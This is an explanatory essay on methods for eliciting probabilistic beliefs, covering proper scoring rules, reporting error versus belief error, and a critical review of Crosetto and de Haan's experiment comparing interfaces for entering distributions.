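# Testing belief elicitation methods with known target distributions and with realised outcomes

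## What an elicitation method is, and why its accuracy is hard to check

Belief elicitation is the practice of asking people how likely they think something is and recording the answer as a probability, or as a set of probabilities covering every value an uncertain quantity could take. Economists, psychologists and forecasters all use it, and economists often use it to explain choices. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player may make a generous proposal out of altruism, or because they believe the other player would reject a low one. The proposal alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but asking the player about that belief might.

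A person's answer is useful only if it matches what they believe. Researchers can't observe beliefs, so they test elicitation methods indirectly. In some experiments, they show subjects a known distribution and ask them to reproduce it, which is called a mimic-the-distribution task. In others, they collect beliefs that subjects already hold and compare them with what later happened. These two kinds of test measure different gaps, as the following example shows.

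### Belief, report and world

On Monday evening a researcher asks a subject to predict Tuesday's maximum temperature. The subject divides 100 points among five bins on a screen, with each point standing for a probability of one per cent. The table shows her entries (the numbers are invented) beside two columns that the researcher never sees.

| Maximum temperature | Belief | Report | True chance | Reporting error | Belief error |
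|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18 °C | 5 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| 18 to 20 °C | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 20 to 22 °C | 45 | 40 | 35 | −5 | +10 |
| 22 to 24 °C | 25 | 20 | 35 | −5 | −10 |
| Above 24 °C | 5 | 10 | 15 | +5 | −10 |

The report is what she entered. Reporting error is the report minus the belief, and belief error is the belief minus the true chance. This subject flattened her belief on its way to the screen, moving ten points out of the range from 20 to 24 degrees and into the two outermost bins. Her belief also ran too cool to begin with. The two errors add up to the gap between the report and the world:

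report − true chance = (report − belief) + (belief − true chance)

On Tuesday the thermometer reads 23 °C, and that reading is all the researcher learns about the "true chance" column. The researcher could work out the true chance for a die or an urn by counting, but for tomorrow's weather it is an idealisation that no instrument can measure.

An elicitation method consists of the question, the interface in which the subject answers it, and the rule by which the experimenter pays her. The method is accurate when reporting error, the gap between her report and her belief, is small whatever she believes. A forecast is good when the report is close to the truth, so an inaccurate method can still produce a good forecast. Suppose a subject believes the chance of an event is 25 per cent, but slips with the slider and enters 35. If the true chance is 35 per cent, the error in her report cancels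 the error in her belief. A perfectly accurate method produces a bad forecast when the subject's belief is wrong, because it records that belief unchanged.

Meteorologists have run experiments similar to the Monday-evening example. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for intervals of maximum or minimum temperature, each with a probability expressing how strongly the forecaster believed the temperature would fall inside it. The study compared variable-width intervals with fixed-width ones, which are closer to a screen of bins.

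Researchers do not always want the same thing from a report. In *Experimental methods*, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) write p for the subject's probability and r for her report, and they state the aim as r = p, or at least a report from which the researcher can work back to p. In a footnote they relay a reviewer's question about whether the experimenter wants the most accurate report of the truth or the "true" belief. The belief may matter more to someone studying why subjects chose as they did, since false beliefs can drive choices too. Charness and colleagues also warn that people may be unaware of their own beliefs and that their answers may depend on how they are asked. Where that happens, researchers have no fixed belief against which to measure reporting error.

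### Consistency and quality

The same distinction arises in weather forecasting. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the correspondence between the forecaster's judgement and the forecast. Quality is the correspondence between the forecast and the matching observation. Value is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers get from using the forecast. In the terms of the table, a consistent forecast has little reporting error, and a forecast of high quality is close to the observed weather. A forecast can have high quality but little value. *Forecast verification*, a website by meteorologists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

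The same site gives an example of a forecaster who may have good reason to be inconsistent. Missing a fog at an airport can have such serious consequences that deliberately forecasting fog too often is justified. If a forecaster announces fog when she thinks it unlikely, comparing her forecasts with the fogs that occurred may not distinguish her from a colleague who sincerely overestimates the chance of fog.

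Murphy argued by example that the level of consistency directly affects both quality and value. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) concludes from his definition that other people cannot assess consistency directly, because the judgement exists only in the forecaster's mind. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) gives a small exception. If a forecast comes from a model with a mistake in it, or includes impossible values such as a negative number of cases, it cannot reflect anyone's best judgement. Checking for such errors does not detect a plausible forecast that differs from what the forecaster thinks.

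In 1968, Robert Winkler and Murphy made a related distinction between skill in stating probabilities and knowledge of the subject. A fisherman may know the local weather well but have little feel for the difference between 70 and 85 per cent, while a statistician new to the harbour understands that difference but knows little about the weather there. Both may forecast badly, but the fisherman needs practice with probabilities and the statistician needs to learn about the local weather.

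### A payment rule that favours the truth

Economists usually try to reduce reporting error by paying subjects for their reports. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a payment. It is called proper if the subject gets her highest expected score by stating her belief. Schlag and colleagues trace the term back at least to Winkler and Murphy's work of 1968. Experimenters most often use the quadratic rule, which is based on a score that Brier published in 1950.

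Take a single event, say a maximum above 22 °C, and let r be the probability the subject reports for it. In one common version her score is

1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens, and 1 − r² if it does not.

If she believes that the event has probability p, she expects a score of

E(r) = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

= 1 − p + 2pr − r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is the negative of a squared distance, so its maximum is zero, which it reaches only at r = p. A risk-neutral subject, who cares only about how much money she can expect on average, therefore does best by reporting her belief.

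Schlag and colleagues describe an equivalent market that may be easier to picture. The price starts at zero and rises, and at each price the subject buys another small slice of a ticket that pays out if the event happens, until she decides to leave. The price at which she leaves is her report. A slice is worth p to her per unit of prize, so she keeps buying until the price reaches p.

With several bins, the rule pays a + b(2rⱼ − Σrᵢ²), where j is the bin that contains the outcome and the experimenter picks the constants a and b, with b positive. The subject's expected payment is then a constant minus b·Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)², so it is again highest when rᵢ = pᵢ in every bin.

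This proof shows which report would earn an idealised subject the most on average, but it cannot show that any actual report was truthful. A subject who types numbers at random is paid under the same proper rule. A high payment is not evidence of honesty either, because someone who believes an event has probability 0.7 but reports 1 receives the maximum payment if the event happens.

The incentive is also weak near the truth. Suppose one unit of score is worth 10 euros and the subject's belief is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she gets 9.10 euros when the event happens and 5.10 when it does not, so she expects 7.90 on average. If she lowers her report to 0.6, the payments become 8.40 and 6.40, and she expects 7.80. She gives up ten cents on average to halve the difference between the two payments, and anyone who dislikes risk may well accept that trade. If her utility is the logarithm of the payment,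 her best report is about 0.62. Schlag and colleagues cite experiments by Offerman and colleagues, and by Armantier and Treich, in which subjects' reports leaned away from the extremes in this way.

One solution is to let the score set the probability of winning a fixed prize. A subject who follows expected utility theory and prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest chance of winning it, whatever her attitude to risk, so the algebra above still holds with chances in place of euros. Schlag and colleagues report a proof that if the experimenter doesn't know the subject's utility function, no rule paying definite sums of money can guarantee a truthful probability, so some randomisation of this kind is necessary.

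Another assumption is that the subject has no other stake in the event. Armantier and Treich paid subjects by the quadratic rule for probabilities about the roll of two dice and let some of them bet separately on the same event. According to Schlag and colleagues, those subjects bet more when the event was more likely but reported lower probabilities than the control group. A low report pays more when the event does not happen, so it partly offsets a lost bet. These subjects may therefore have reported low probabilities even though they knew the correct odds.

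### What can stand in for the belief

A belief can't be observed directly, so a test needs a benchmark to stand in for it. Schlag and colleagues list four that researchers have used.

Researchers can induce the belief. Hao and Houser, for instance, showed subjects how many black and white chips were in a bag and then tried to recover the probability that the subjects attached to drawing one colour. It seems safe to assume that subjects believe the proportion they have just seen, in which case the difference between report and proportion is reporting error. But people may not treat a stated chance as they treat their own hunches, especially hunches about what another player will do. And when the answer is a probability, the task becomes trivial, because the experimenter tells subjects that the probability is x and then asks them what it is. Some experimenters avoid this by supplying only the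 information from which subjects could calculate x, but this mixes calculation errors with reporting errors.

The mimic-the-distribution task is the most direct member of this family. The displayed target takes the place of the belief, so the subject has nothing to infer. The objection that the task is trivial is weaker here than for a single number, because someone can know the shape of a distribution and still fail to reproduce it with sliders or bins. The copying experiments test how well subjects reproduce the shape.

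The realised-outcome task falls under another of the four benchmarks, correspondence with the empirical distribution. In economics, researchers usually ask subjects what another subject will do and compare their answers with how often people in that treatment did it. Schlag and colleagues object that beliefs need not be correct, and that economists want reliable elicitation methods partly because beliefs may be wrong. An accurate method can therefore look bad. They imagine overconfident subjects under two versions of the quadratic rule, one plain and one corrected for risk attitudes. Using the figures from above, suppose the event happens 62 per cent of the time, the subject believes its probability is 0.70, and her dislike of risk lowers her report under the plain rule to 0.62. The plain rule then appears perfect, while the corrected rule appears eight points worse because it correctly recovers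 her belief of 0.70. The objection does not apply if the researcher only wanted a good prediction.

A researcher can also check whether reported beliefs agree with behaviour. If beliefs guide choices, reports from a better method should predict choices better. This comparison needs a model of how beliefs lead to choices, including what the subject cares about, and a mismatch may arise because the model is wrong. Charness and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that a die is loaded and truthfully reports this, but bets as if it were fair because the calculations are easier.

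The last benchmark is additivity, which means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events that cover every case should sum to one. If the underlying beliefs are additive, a valid method must produce additive reports, but many invalid methods could too. The check is uninformative for the Monday-evening screen because the interface makes the bins add up to 100 whatever the subject thinks.

Schlag and colleagues consider direct inducement the least problematic of the four. In their view, the others assume away what makes subjective beliefs worth studying, such as miscalibration and overconfidence. They think a good method must reliably recover induced probabilities, but that this may not be sufficient. That seems right, and the evidence gives their caution some support. Their survey reports that Wang found the quadratic rule brings reports closer to the empirical distribution than simply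 asking does, while Hollard and colleagues found the reverse. Different subject pools or kinds of event might explain the conflict. Even if the studies agreed, they would not show which method's reports were closer to the subjects' beliefs.

### Three conditions for a valid method

Schlag and colleagues advise testing the assumptions on which a method rests. They name three, adapted from a list by Staël von Holstein, who drew on de Finetti. They argue that a comparison with a contestable benchmark matters less once a researcher has established all three.

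The incentive theory has to hold, which typically means that subjects' utility functions and the way they make decisions must match the proof's assumptions. One assumption behind the plain quadratic rule is that subjects are risk neutral, which the evidence tends not to support.

Subjects also have to understand what the incentives imply. An experimenter can announce that truthful reporting pays best and attach the proof to the instructions, but Charness and colleagues doubt that this produces the same answers as understanding would. In their review of the comparisons, theoretically robust but complex methods do not systematically outperform asking people for their beliefs without any reward. They conjecture that complexity is the reason. Experimenters often quiz subjects on the rules beforehand, but this is only a partial check, because a subject may read a payoff table correctly and still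 not see why misreporting her belief costs her money.

Finally, subjects have to be able to translate what they believe into the response format. Schlag and colleagues cite a study by Lipkus and colleagues in which people generally could not convert between probabilities, percentages and frequencies. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which subjects' answers at different times agreed least when they typed numbers, more when they set a probability wheel, and most when they used a probability bar. This agreement shows only that answers are repeatable, since a subject can make the same mistake twice. To check whether the translation is right, the experimenter has to know what the subject is trying to express, and the simplest way to know this is to show the subject a distribution to report.

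## Experiments in which subjects copy a displayed distribution

In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan (2023) compared four interfaces by asking 372 people to copy bar graphs. Each person used one interface and was paid more for closer copies. Crosetto and de Haan had designed one of the interfaces, Click-and-Drag, and before collecting the data they registered a prediction that it would beat the other three.

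### The task

Each subject saw a small bar graph in the top right corner of the screen and had to recreate it in a larger frame in the middle. Every five points of accuracy earned one US cent, and a perfect copy earned 20 cents. Over 24 screens a subject could earn up to $4.80, plus a fixed 50 cents.

The graphs had four increasingly complex shapes: a symmetric bell, a skewed shape with one peak, a lopsided shape with two peaks, and the same two-peaked shape with random noise that made the bars jagged. Subjects copied each shape over 7, 15 and 30 bins, with 45 seconds per screen. They then copied mirror images of these twelve graphs, with 15 seconds per screen. Nobody could submit early, so rushing saved no time.

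All subjects saw the screens in the same order. The 15-second screens came after all the 45-second ones, and the 30-bin graphs came last in each half. A drop in accuracy on these screens could therefore be partly due to tiredness, and practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty. The shared order doesn't favour any interface by itself, but a tedious interface may tire people sooner.

Crosetto and de Haan recruited subjects in June 2022 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. They accepted only people in the United States with at least 500 completed jobs and an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Subjects practised for up to 90 seconds and then had three attempts at four questions about the instructions. Between 37 and 49 per cent of each group answered all four correctly on the first attempt. The final groups had 95 people each for Click-and-Drag and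 Distribution, and 91 each for Slider and Text. The Slider group was on average about three and a half years older than the others, which might have slowed it a little.

### Four ways of entering a distribution

In the Text interface, the subject types the height of each bar into a field below it. Economists have long used this format, usually with two to five bins, because it is easy to program. In the Slider interface, the subject instead drags each bar up or down with the mouse. In both, the software rescales the entries to sum to one, so the subject doesn't have to do the arithmetic. She still has to set every bar separately, so 30 bins take many more actions than seven.

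In Click-and-Drag, subjects draw an outline by clicking to place anchor points. The software joins the points with straight lines and sets the height of each bar from the line above it. Subjects can drag a point to move it or click on it to remove it. Five or six points may be enough for a rough bell shape, whether there are 7 bins or 30. A jagged graph needs many more because the outline changes direction at almost every bar.

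The interface called Distribution starts with a wide bell curve already on the screen, and three handles change its position, width and lean. Crosetto and de Haan modelled it on the tool that forecasters use on the prediction website Metaculus. They asked Metaculus for the code but did not get enough to copy the tool exactly, so they built their own version from the skew-normal distribution. With φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the height of a skew-normal curve at x is

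(2/ω) · φ(z) · Φ(αz), where z = (x − ξ)/ω.

The middle handle sets the location ξ, and the distance between the outer handles sets the scale ω. The shape α depends on how much further one outer handle is from the middle handle than the other is. When the two distances are equal, α is zero, so Φ(αz) is one half everywhere and the distribution is normal.

A skew-normal curve has only one peak, so no setting of three handles can reproduce a bimodal target, and subjects would lose points on those screens however hard they tried. Crosetto and De Haan list this limited range of shapes as a drawback of such tools in their talk slides, *How to elicit beliefs when the distribution matters* (2023). Their instructions did tell Distribution users that they could add more sliders, although the article describes only three handles. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World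 Contexts* (2025) describes a more flexible tool of this type, a forecasting interface with three sliders in which participants could combine up to five weighted curves, and two would be enough to make two peaks.

### What the accuracy score measures

Let tᵢ be the target's probability for bin i and rᵢ the subject's report. Crosetto and de Haan define accuracy as

100 × (1 − Σ|rᵢ − tᵢ|).

An exact copy scores 100. A screen with every bar at zero scores 0, because the differences then sum to the target's total, which is 1.

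Suppose the target is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1. The table compares two reports.

| Bin | Target | Flat report | Difference | Shifted report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | | | 60 | | 20 |

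The subject who entered the flat report scores 60 but may have noticed only that the target had five bars. The other subject saw a peak with lower bars on either side and drew nearly that shape, one bin too far to the right, but scores 20. This ranking would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether an interface lets people express the shape of a belief. It would be correct for a researcher who cared about the average, since the flat report has the same mean as the target and the shifted report's mean is almost a full bin too high.

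When a report sums to one, each misplaced point of probability counts twice, once in the bin where it is missing and once in the bin where it is surplus. A score of 60 therefore means that 20 of the 100 points are in the wrong bins. A point misplaced by one bin lowers the score by the same amount as a point misplaced by the whole length of the scale. The subject from Monday evening, who moved ten points of her temperature forecast into the outermost bins, would have scored 80 against her own belief, but that belief cannot be observed.

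The formula can also give negative scores. A subject who puts everything into one bin that has no probability in the target gets −100. Crosetto and De Haan (2022) say in their working paper, *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, that the score used for payment lay between 0 and 100, so a very bad copy presumably earned the same as a blank screen.

Unfinished copies can also score badly. Suppose time runs out when a Slider user has copied the bars that hold 60 per cent of the target's probability and the rest are still at zero. If the software rescales her bars to sum to one before scoring, the finished bars become too tall and she scores only 20. If it scores the raw heights, she scores 60. Either way, she loses points for bars she might have copied perfectly with more time.

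The starting position matters for the same reason. A subject who does nothing in Click-and-Drag, Slider or Text gets zero, but a subject who leaves Distribution's bell curve alone gets whatever that curve scores. If the starting curve were 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 (an invented example), she would get 80 on the target in the table and 40 on a two-peaked target of 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15, 0.3. Had Slider started with five equal bars, a subject who did nothing would have scored 60 on the first target, as the flat report did. The experiment therefore compares each input tool together with its starting position, so a difference in average scores could come from either or both.

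Crosetto and de Haan say they had no practical way to start the Distribution interface from zero and still show subjects how it worked. They write in the working paper that the interface has "a huge advantage, by design", and that this biases the comparisons of speed and time pressure in its favour. On a web page with the same title as the article, they call the advantage unfair.

### How accurately subjects copied the graphs

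The table gives the mean accuracies that Crosetto and de Haan report.

| Screens | Click-and-Drag | Slider | Text | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| 45 seconds | 65.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| 15 seconds | 55.4 | 38.5 | 33.4 | 46.0 |
| 7 bins | 68.5 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 48.3 |
| 15 bins | 61.6 | 52.3 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| 30 bins | 51.8 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| Symmetric | 70.3 | 45.2 | 40.8 | 60.1 |
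| Skewed | 68.3 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Bimodal | 54.1 | 50.4 | 43.5 | 37.4 |
| Random | 50.0 | 52.4 | 46.3 | 35.2 |

Overall, Click-and-Drag users came closest to the targets, as the economists had predicted. They measure the lead with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When they treat every screen as a separate observation, d is 0.41 against Slider, 0.56 against Distribution and 0.59 against Text. But one person's 24 screens are not independent, because a careless subject is likely to be careless on many of them. When the economists average each subject's scores first and compare people, d rises to 0.87 against Slider and 1.14 against each of the other two. The gap in points is about the same, but averaging removes the variation between easy and hard screens, so the gap is larger relative to the remaining spread.

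The overall ranking holds under this stricter test, but two comparisons by target shape lose statistical significance. On bimodal targets, the p-value for the lead over Slider rises from 0.04 when each screen counts separately to 0.14 when each person does. On random targets, the p-value for the lead over Text rises from just under 0.05 to 0.20. Crosetto and de Haan nevertheless say that all their results stay qualitatively the same.

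The lead over Slider is 26 points at 30 bins and 9 at 15 bins, while at 7 bins Slider is ahead by 2. The 30-bin screens account for more than three quarters of the overall gap. The size of that gap therefore depends on the mix of screens the experimenters chose, and with only 7-bin graphs they would not have found a lead over Slider.

The results for individual screens show the same pattern. Click-and-Drag had the highest mean on 15 of the 24 screens, and Slider had a higher mean than Click-and-Drag on eight. Six of those eight had 7 bins and two had 15. Slider's biggest lead was on the random graph with 7 bins and 45 seconds, where its users scored 84.8 and Click-and-Drag users scored 68.4. That fits how the tools work, since an outline saves little effort when every bar needs its own anchor point. Distribution beat Click-and-Drag on one screen, the random graph with 30 bins and 15 seconds,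 by 36.1 to 23.0. Its three handles probably didn't help users copy 30 jagged bars in that time, and Crosetto and de Haan attribute the result to the curve that was already there.

Slider and Text users did worse on the symmetric bell than on the random graphs, although the experimenters had meant the bell to be the easiest shape. This is possibly because people who set the bars from left to right ran out of time in the low tail, before they reached the peak that holds most of the probability. On the symmetric graph with 30 bins and 15 seconds, Slider users averaged 10 points and Text users 7. With scores that low, they seem more likely to have left the graph unfinished than to have misread it.

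### Speed and subjects' opinions

Crosetto and de Haan tracked accuracy over time by having the software record it whenever a subject clicked or moved between text fields. On the 15-second screens, Click-and-Drag users had reached an accuracy of about 20 after five seconds, and Slider and Text users about 3. This is roughly what one would expect, because two or three anchor points in Click-and-Drag fill in many bars at once. Distribution users began with higher accuracy but improved most slowly.

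The economists argue that a fast tool is less likely to cause misreporting through fatigue or carelessness. The experiment gives some indirect support for this, since users of the slower tools left more screens untouched. It doesn't show that subjects who quickly sketch their beliefs report them more faithfully than subjects who take their time.

Subjects rated their interface on three scales from 1 to 7, on which lower numbers are better.

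| Rating | Click-and-Drag | Slider | Text | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to use | 3.77 | 3.95 | 4.16 | 4.51 |
| Frustrating | 3.59 | 3.74 | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Difficult to understand | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.43 | 4.05 |

These differences are smaller than the differences in accuracy. Click-and-Drag did significantly better than Distribution on all three scales, with effect sizes between 0.36 and 0.44, and subjects found it less frustrating than Text (d = 0.37). It did not differ significantly from Slider on any scale. According to the abstract, subjects found Click-and-Drag more intuitive and less frustrating, which is fair for the comparison with Distribution but overstates the one with Slider. In addition, 149 subjects left written comments. Software that scores the emotional tone of words rated the Click-and-Drag comments the most positive, but the differences between the groups were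 not significant.

### Subjects who stopped trying

Subjects had to stay on each screen until the time ran out, but they could choose not to work on the task. Crosetto and de Haan count a subject as idle on a screen if she barely interacted with it and improved her score by less than five points from the starting position. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

| | Click-and-Drag | Slider | Text | Distribution |
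|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of idle screens, out of 24 | 0.97 | 1.54 | 4.07 | 11.36 |
| Subjects never idle | 45% | 26% | 5% | 0% |
| Subjects idle on three screens or fewer | 90 of 95 | 83 of 91 | 47 of 91 | 2 of 95 |
| Mean accuracy of all subjects | 60.6 | 49.1 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| Mean accuracy of those idle on three or fewer | 61.8 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 67.1 |

Distribution users were idle on almost half their screens, where their final score was within five points of the starting curve's score. The group's average of 47.4 is therefore weak evidence of how well people can copy a graph with the three handles.

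The economists suggest that subjects stopped because the handles were hard to use and they settled for the money they were already getting. The frustration ratings suggest that the money was important. Distribution and Text users reported almost the same frustration, 4.28 and 4.24, yet Distribution users were idle nearly three times as often, and only they earned anything for doing nothing. The definition of idleness may also count some Distribution users too readily, because a person who makes one small, sensible adjustment to a curve that already fits fairly well may gain less than five points.

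To check whether idleness explained the results, Crosetto and de Haan repeated the comparison using only subjects who had been idle on at most three screens. Click-and-Drag still scored higher overall than Slider and Text. Text improved by ten points and overtook Slider, and on the seven-bin graphs the remaining Text users scored 74.3, compared with 70.1 for Click-and-Drag users.

This second comparison includes nearly all the Click-and-Drag users but only about half of the Text users. People who persevere with a tedious tool are probably more diligent than those who give up, so the remaining groups may differ in diligence as well as in interface. The full sample is the better guide for someone choosing a tool for an online survey, because the survey's respondents will also include people who give up.

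The check is uninformative for Distribution because only two people are left. They scored 67.1 on average, higher than the Click-and-Drag group, but the difference is not statistically significant, and with two people it could hardly be. Crosetto and de Haan conclude that good results with Distribution take motivation and dedication. That may be true, but two unusually persistent subjects are weak evidence for it. Crosetto and de Haan also write that their results are robust to removing the idle subjects, but this holds only for the comparisons with Slider and Text.

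A follow-up experiment could separate the effect of the tool from that of its starting position by giving half of the Click-and-Drag users a starting bell curve. Crosetto and de Haan suggest varying the starting distribution in future research. They left Click-and-Drag empty because they thought a starting curve might draw subjects towards it. Another option is to pay Distribution users only for what they add to the starting score, so that leaving the curve alone would earn nothing.

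### What copying leaves out

In a copying task, attitudes to risk do not affect the incentive to copy accurately, because a closer copy earns more and the payment does not depend on an uncertain event. If one group copies much better than another, the likely causes are the interface, its starting position and the subjects' effort.

The task tests only whether subjects can read a graph and enter it. The instructions called it a graph-matching task and asked subjects to make the same bar graph in a larger frame, and none of the four comprehension questions was about probability. Subjects could have scored 100 without knowing that the bars stood for probabilities, or even what a distribution is.

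Stating a belief involves more than copying a displayed distribution. A person has to form the belief from what she knows and recall it when asked. She then has to translate it into the response format, which is the third condition that Schlag and colleagues set for a valid method. If she thinks that tomorrow will be "warm, probably not hot", she must decide how tall the bar from 22 to 24 degrees should be. In the copying task, the target already shows her the height of each bar. Accurate copying is therefore necessary for a good interface, but not sufficient. If people cannot enter a shape that is in front of them, they are unlikely to do better with one that exists only in their heads.

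The displayed target also gives subjects a way to check their work. If an interface tends to make every report smooth, a subject copying a jagged graph can see the mismatch and correct it. When she enters her own belief, she has no graph to compare it with. If that belief is vague, as Crosetto and de Haan say many beliefs are, she may accept the first reasonable-looking curve, so an interface that did well in the copying task could still influence what she reports. Crosetto and de Haan also had their subjects use the same four interfaces to forecast a temperature in New York, with no target displayed.

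### Objections to the design

Crosetto and de Haan acknowledge that a graph is only one way to convey a distribution and may not resemble what people have in mind when they think about uncertainty. They reply that graphs are the most common way in statistics and that other researchers can easily test alternatives. This does not answer the objection, and the choice of a graph also affects the ranking. A Text user has to estimate the height of each bar and turn it into a number, while a Slider user only has to drag a bar until it looks right. If the target were a table of numbers, the Text user could type them in, and the Slider user would have to convert them into bar heights. Text might then rank much higher than it did in this experiment.

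In *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021) showed respondents 100 results drawn from the target distribution, for about half a second each, instead of a finished graph. Respondents therefore had to form an impression of the distribution before they could reproduce it.

The time limit is harder to defend as a test of accuracy. With 30 bins, a Slider or Text user had one and a half seconds per bar on the 45-second screens and half a second on the 15-second ones. When the time was cut from 45 to 15 seconds, Slider users lost 21 points and Text users 19, but Click-and-Drag users lost only 10. Crosetto and de Haan wanted to see how each tool performs under pressure, since in practice people often state their beliefs as one small task among many. That is a good reason to care about speed, and the experiment shows which tool gets the most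 done in 15 or 45 seconds, but it cannot show how accurate subjects would be with unlimited time. An untimed version that recorded how long people took would measure speed and accuracy separately.

The economists say that their results hold only for the shapes they tested, and that Slider and even Text would do very well if all the probability were in two particular bins. Such beliefs are not unusual. For example, someone may expect a committee either to keep an interest rate where it is or to raise it by a quarter of a point. The smallest graph in the experiment had seven bins, but experimenters who use Text usually have between two and five. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that Click-and-Drag would work better than Slider for a five-bin question.

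Scores were low for a seemingly simple task, which Crosetto and de Haan attribute to their subject pool. They write that accuracy on individual screens never went much above 80, although Slider users averaged almost 83 on one screen and almost 85 on another. They chose Mechanical Turk because they wanted an interface that anyone could use with minimal instructions. Laboratory subjects would probably leave fewer screens idle, which could raise scores for Distribution and Text more than for Click-and-Drag, where few screens were idle to begin with. The ranking might therefore change with different subjects, but only a new experiment can show whether it would.

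The economists also name a "crucial missing competitor", Distribution Builder, in which subjects build up each bar by adding small, equal units of probability. They suggest a second contest that would include it. Leemann and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, in which respondents placed 100 balls into bins, but they compared it with series of survey questions and not with Click-and-Drag or the other three interfaces. Their results therefore don't show how such a tool would have ranked in the economists' contest.

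## Experiments in which subjects are told the probability or can calculate it

An experimenter can test a payment rule by asking subjects for a probability they already know. If the rule works, they should report that probability, and any difference is reporting error. Subjects in these experiments usually enter a single number, so the incentives matter more than the tools for drawing whole distributions.

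### Two ways to induce a belief

The simplest way is to state the chance or display it, as Hao and Houser did with their bag of black and white chips.

The experimenter can instead supply evidence from which the subject can calculate the answer with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability. Suppose a Red urn holds four red balls and one blue ball, and a Blue urn holds one red ball and four blue ones (the numbers are invented). The experimenter secretly picks an urn, with a 30 per cent chance of picking the Red one, and draws a red ball from it. How likely is it that she picked the Red urn? In 100 such rounds she would pick the Red urn about 30 times and draw a red ball in 24 of them. She would pick the Blue urn 70 times and draw a red ball in 14. So 24 of the 38 red balls come from the Red urn:

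P(Red urn, given a red ball) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

If she puts the ball back and draws a second red one, the probability rises to 0.87.

Suppose a subject sees the first red ball and reports 70 per cent. She may have correctly worked out 63 per cent and set the slider carelessly, a reporting error of +7 points. Or she may have forgotten that the Blue urn was more likely to be picked, arrived at 80 per cent, and then lowered her report by ten points because of how the experimenter pays her. That would be a belief error of +17 points and a reporting error of −10. The researcher sees the same seven-point error in both cases, so a stated chance gives a cleaner test.

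Economists have tried and failed to recover an induced probability from subjects' predictions about a random event. The economists' estimates were too high for low probabilities and too low for high ones.

Hao and Houser used a payment method named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The subject reports a percentage B, and the computer draws a number W between 0 and 100. If W is no higher than B, she wins a prize if the event happens. If W is higher, she gets a lottery ticket with a W per cent chance of the same prize. Suppose she believes the event has a 70 per cent chance but reports 60. If W is 65, she gets the 65 per cent ticket when she would rather have bet on the event. In the clock version, W rises on the screen until the subject would rather have the ticket. Healy and Kagel's undated slides, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, list the clock version as the winner of Hao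 and Houser's 2012 comparison. Both versions reward the same report, so the result suggests that how experimenters present an incentive can matter as much as the incentive itself.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a subject who dislikes risk does best by moving her report towards 50 per cent. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed giving her a chance at a fixed prize instead. She wins if her prediction error, measured by a formula the experimenter announces, is smaller than a random number. For a single event and a report of r, her chance of winning equals her score under the quadratic rule, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Experimenters can produce these chances without showing anyone a formula by having a computer draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the subject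 wins unless both numbers are above her report, which has probability (1 − r)². If the event does not happen, she wins unless both are below it, which has probability r².

Since the subject can end up with only two amounts, say 8 dollars or nothing, her expected utility is

u(0) + [u(8) − u(0)] × (overall chance of winning).

So as long as she prefers 8 dollars to nothing, she does best by reporting her belief, whatever her attitude to risk. The table shows the chances for someone who believes the event has probability 0.8.

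| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | If it does not | Overall chance for a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

She should base her report on the last column, but she has to calculate it herself by weighting the two middle columns. If she only compares the middle columns, moving from 0.8 to 0.7 looks attractive, since she gives up 5 points in one case and gains 15 in the other. As under the quadratic rule, the loss from this mistake is small. It lowers her overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents when the prize is 8 dollars.

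In Hossain and Okui's experiments, subjects reported probabilities closer to the true ones under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. Each subject used both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each subject only one rule, as researchers normally do, and found the same result. This is good evidence that reports are more accurate under the binarized rule than under the quadratic one, but many reports under the binarized rule could still be false.

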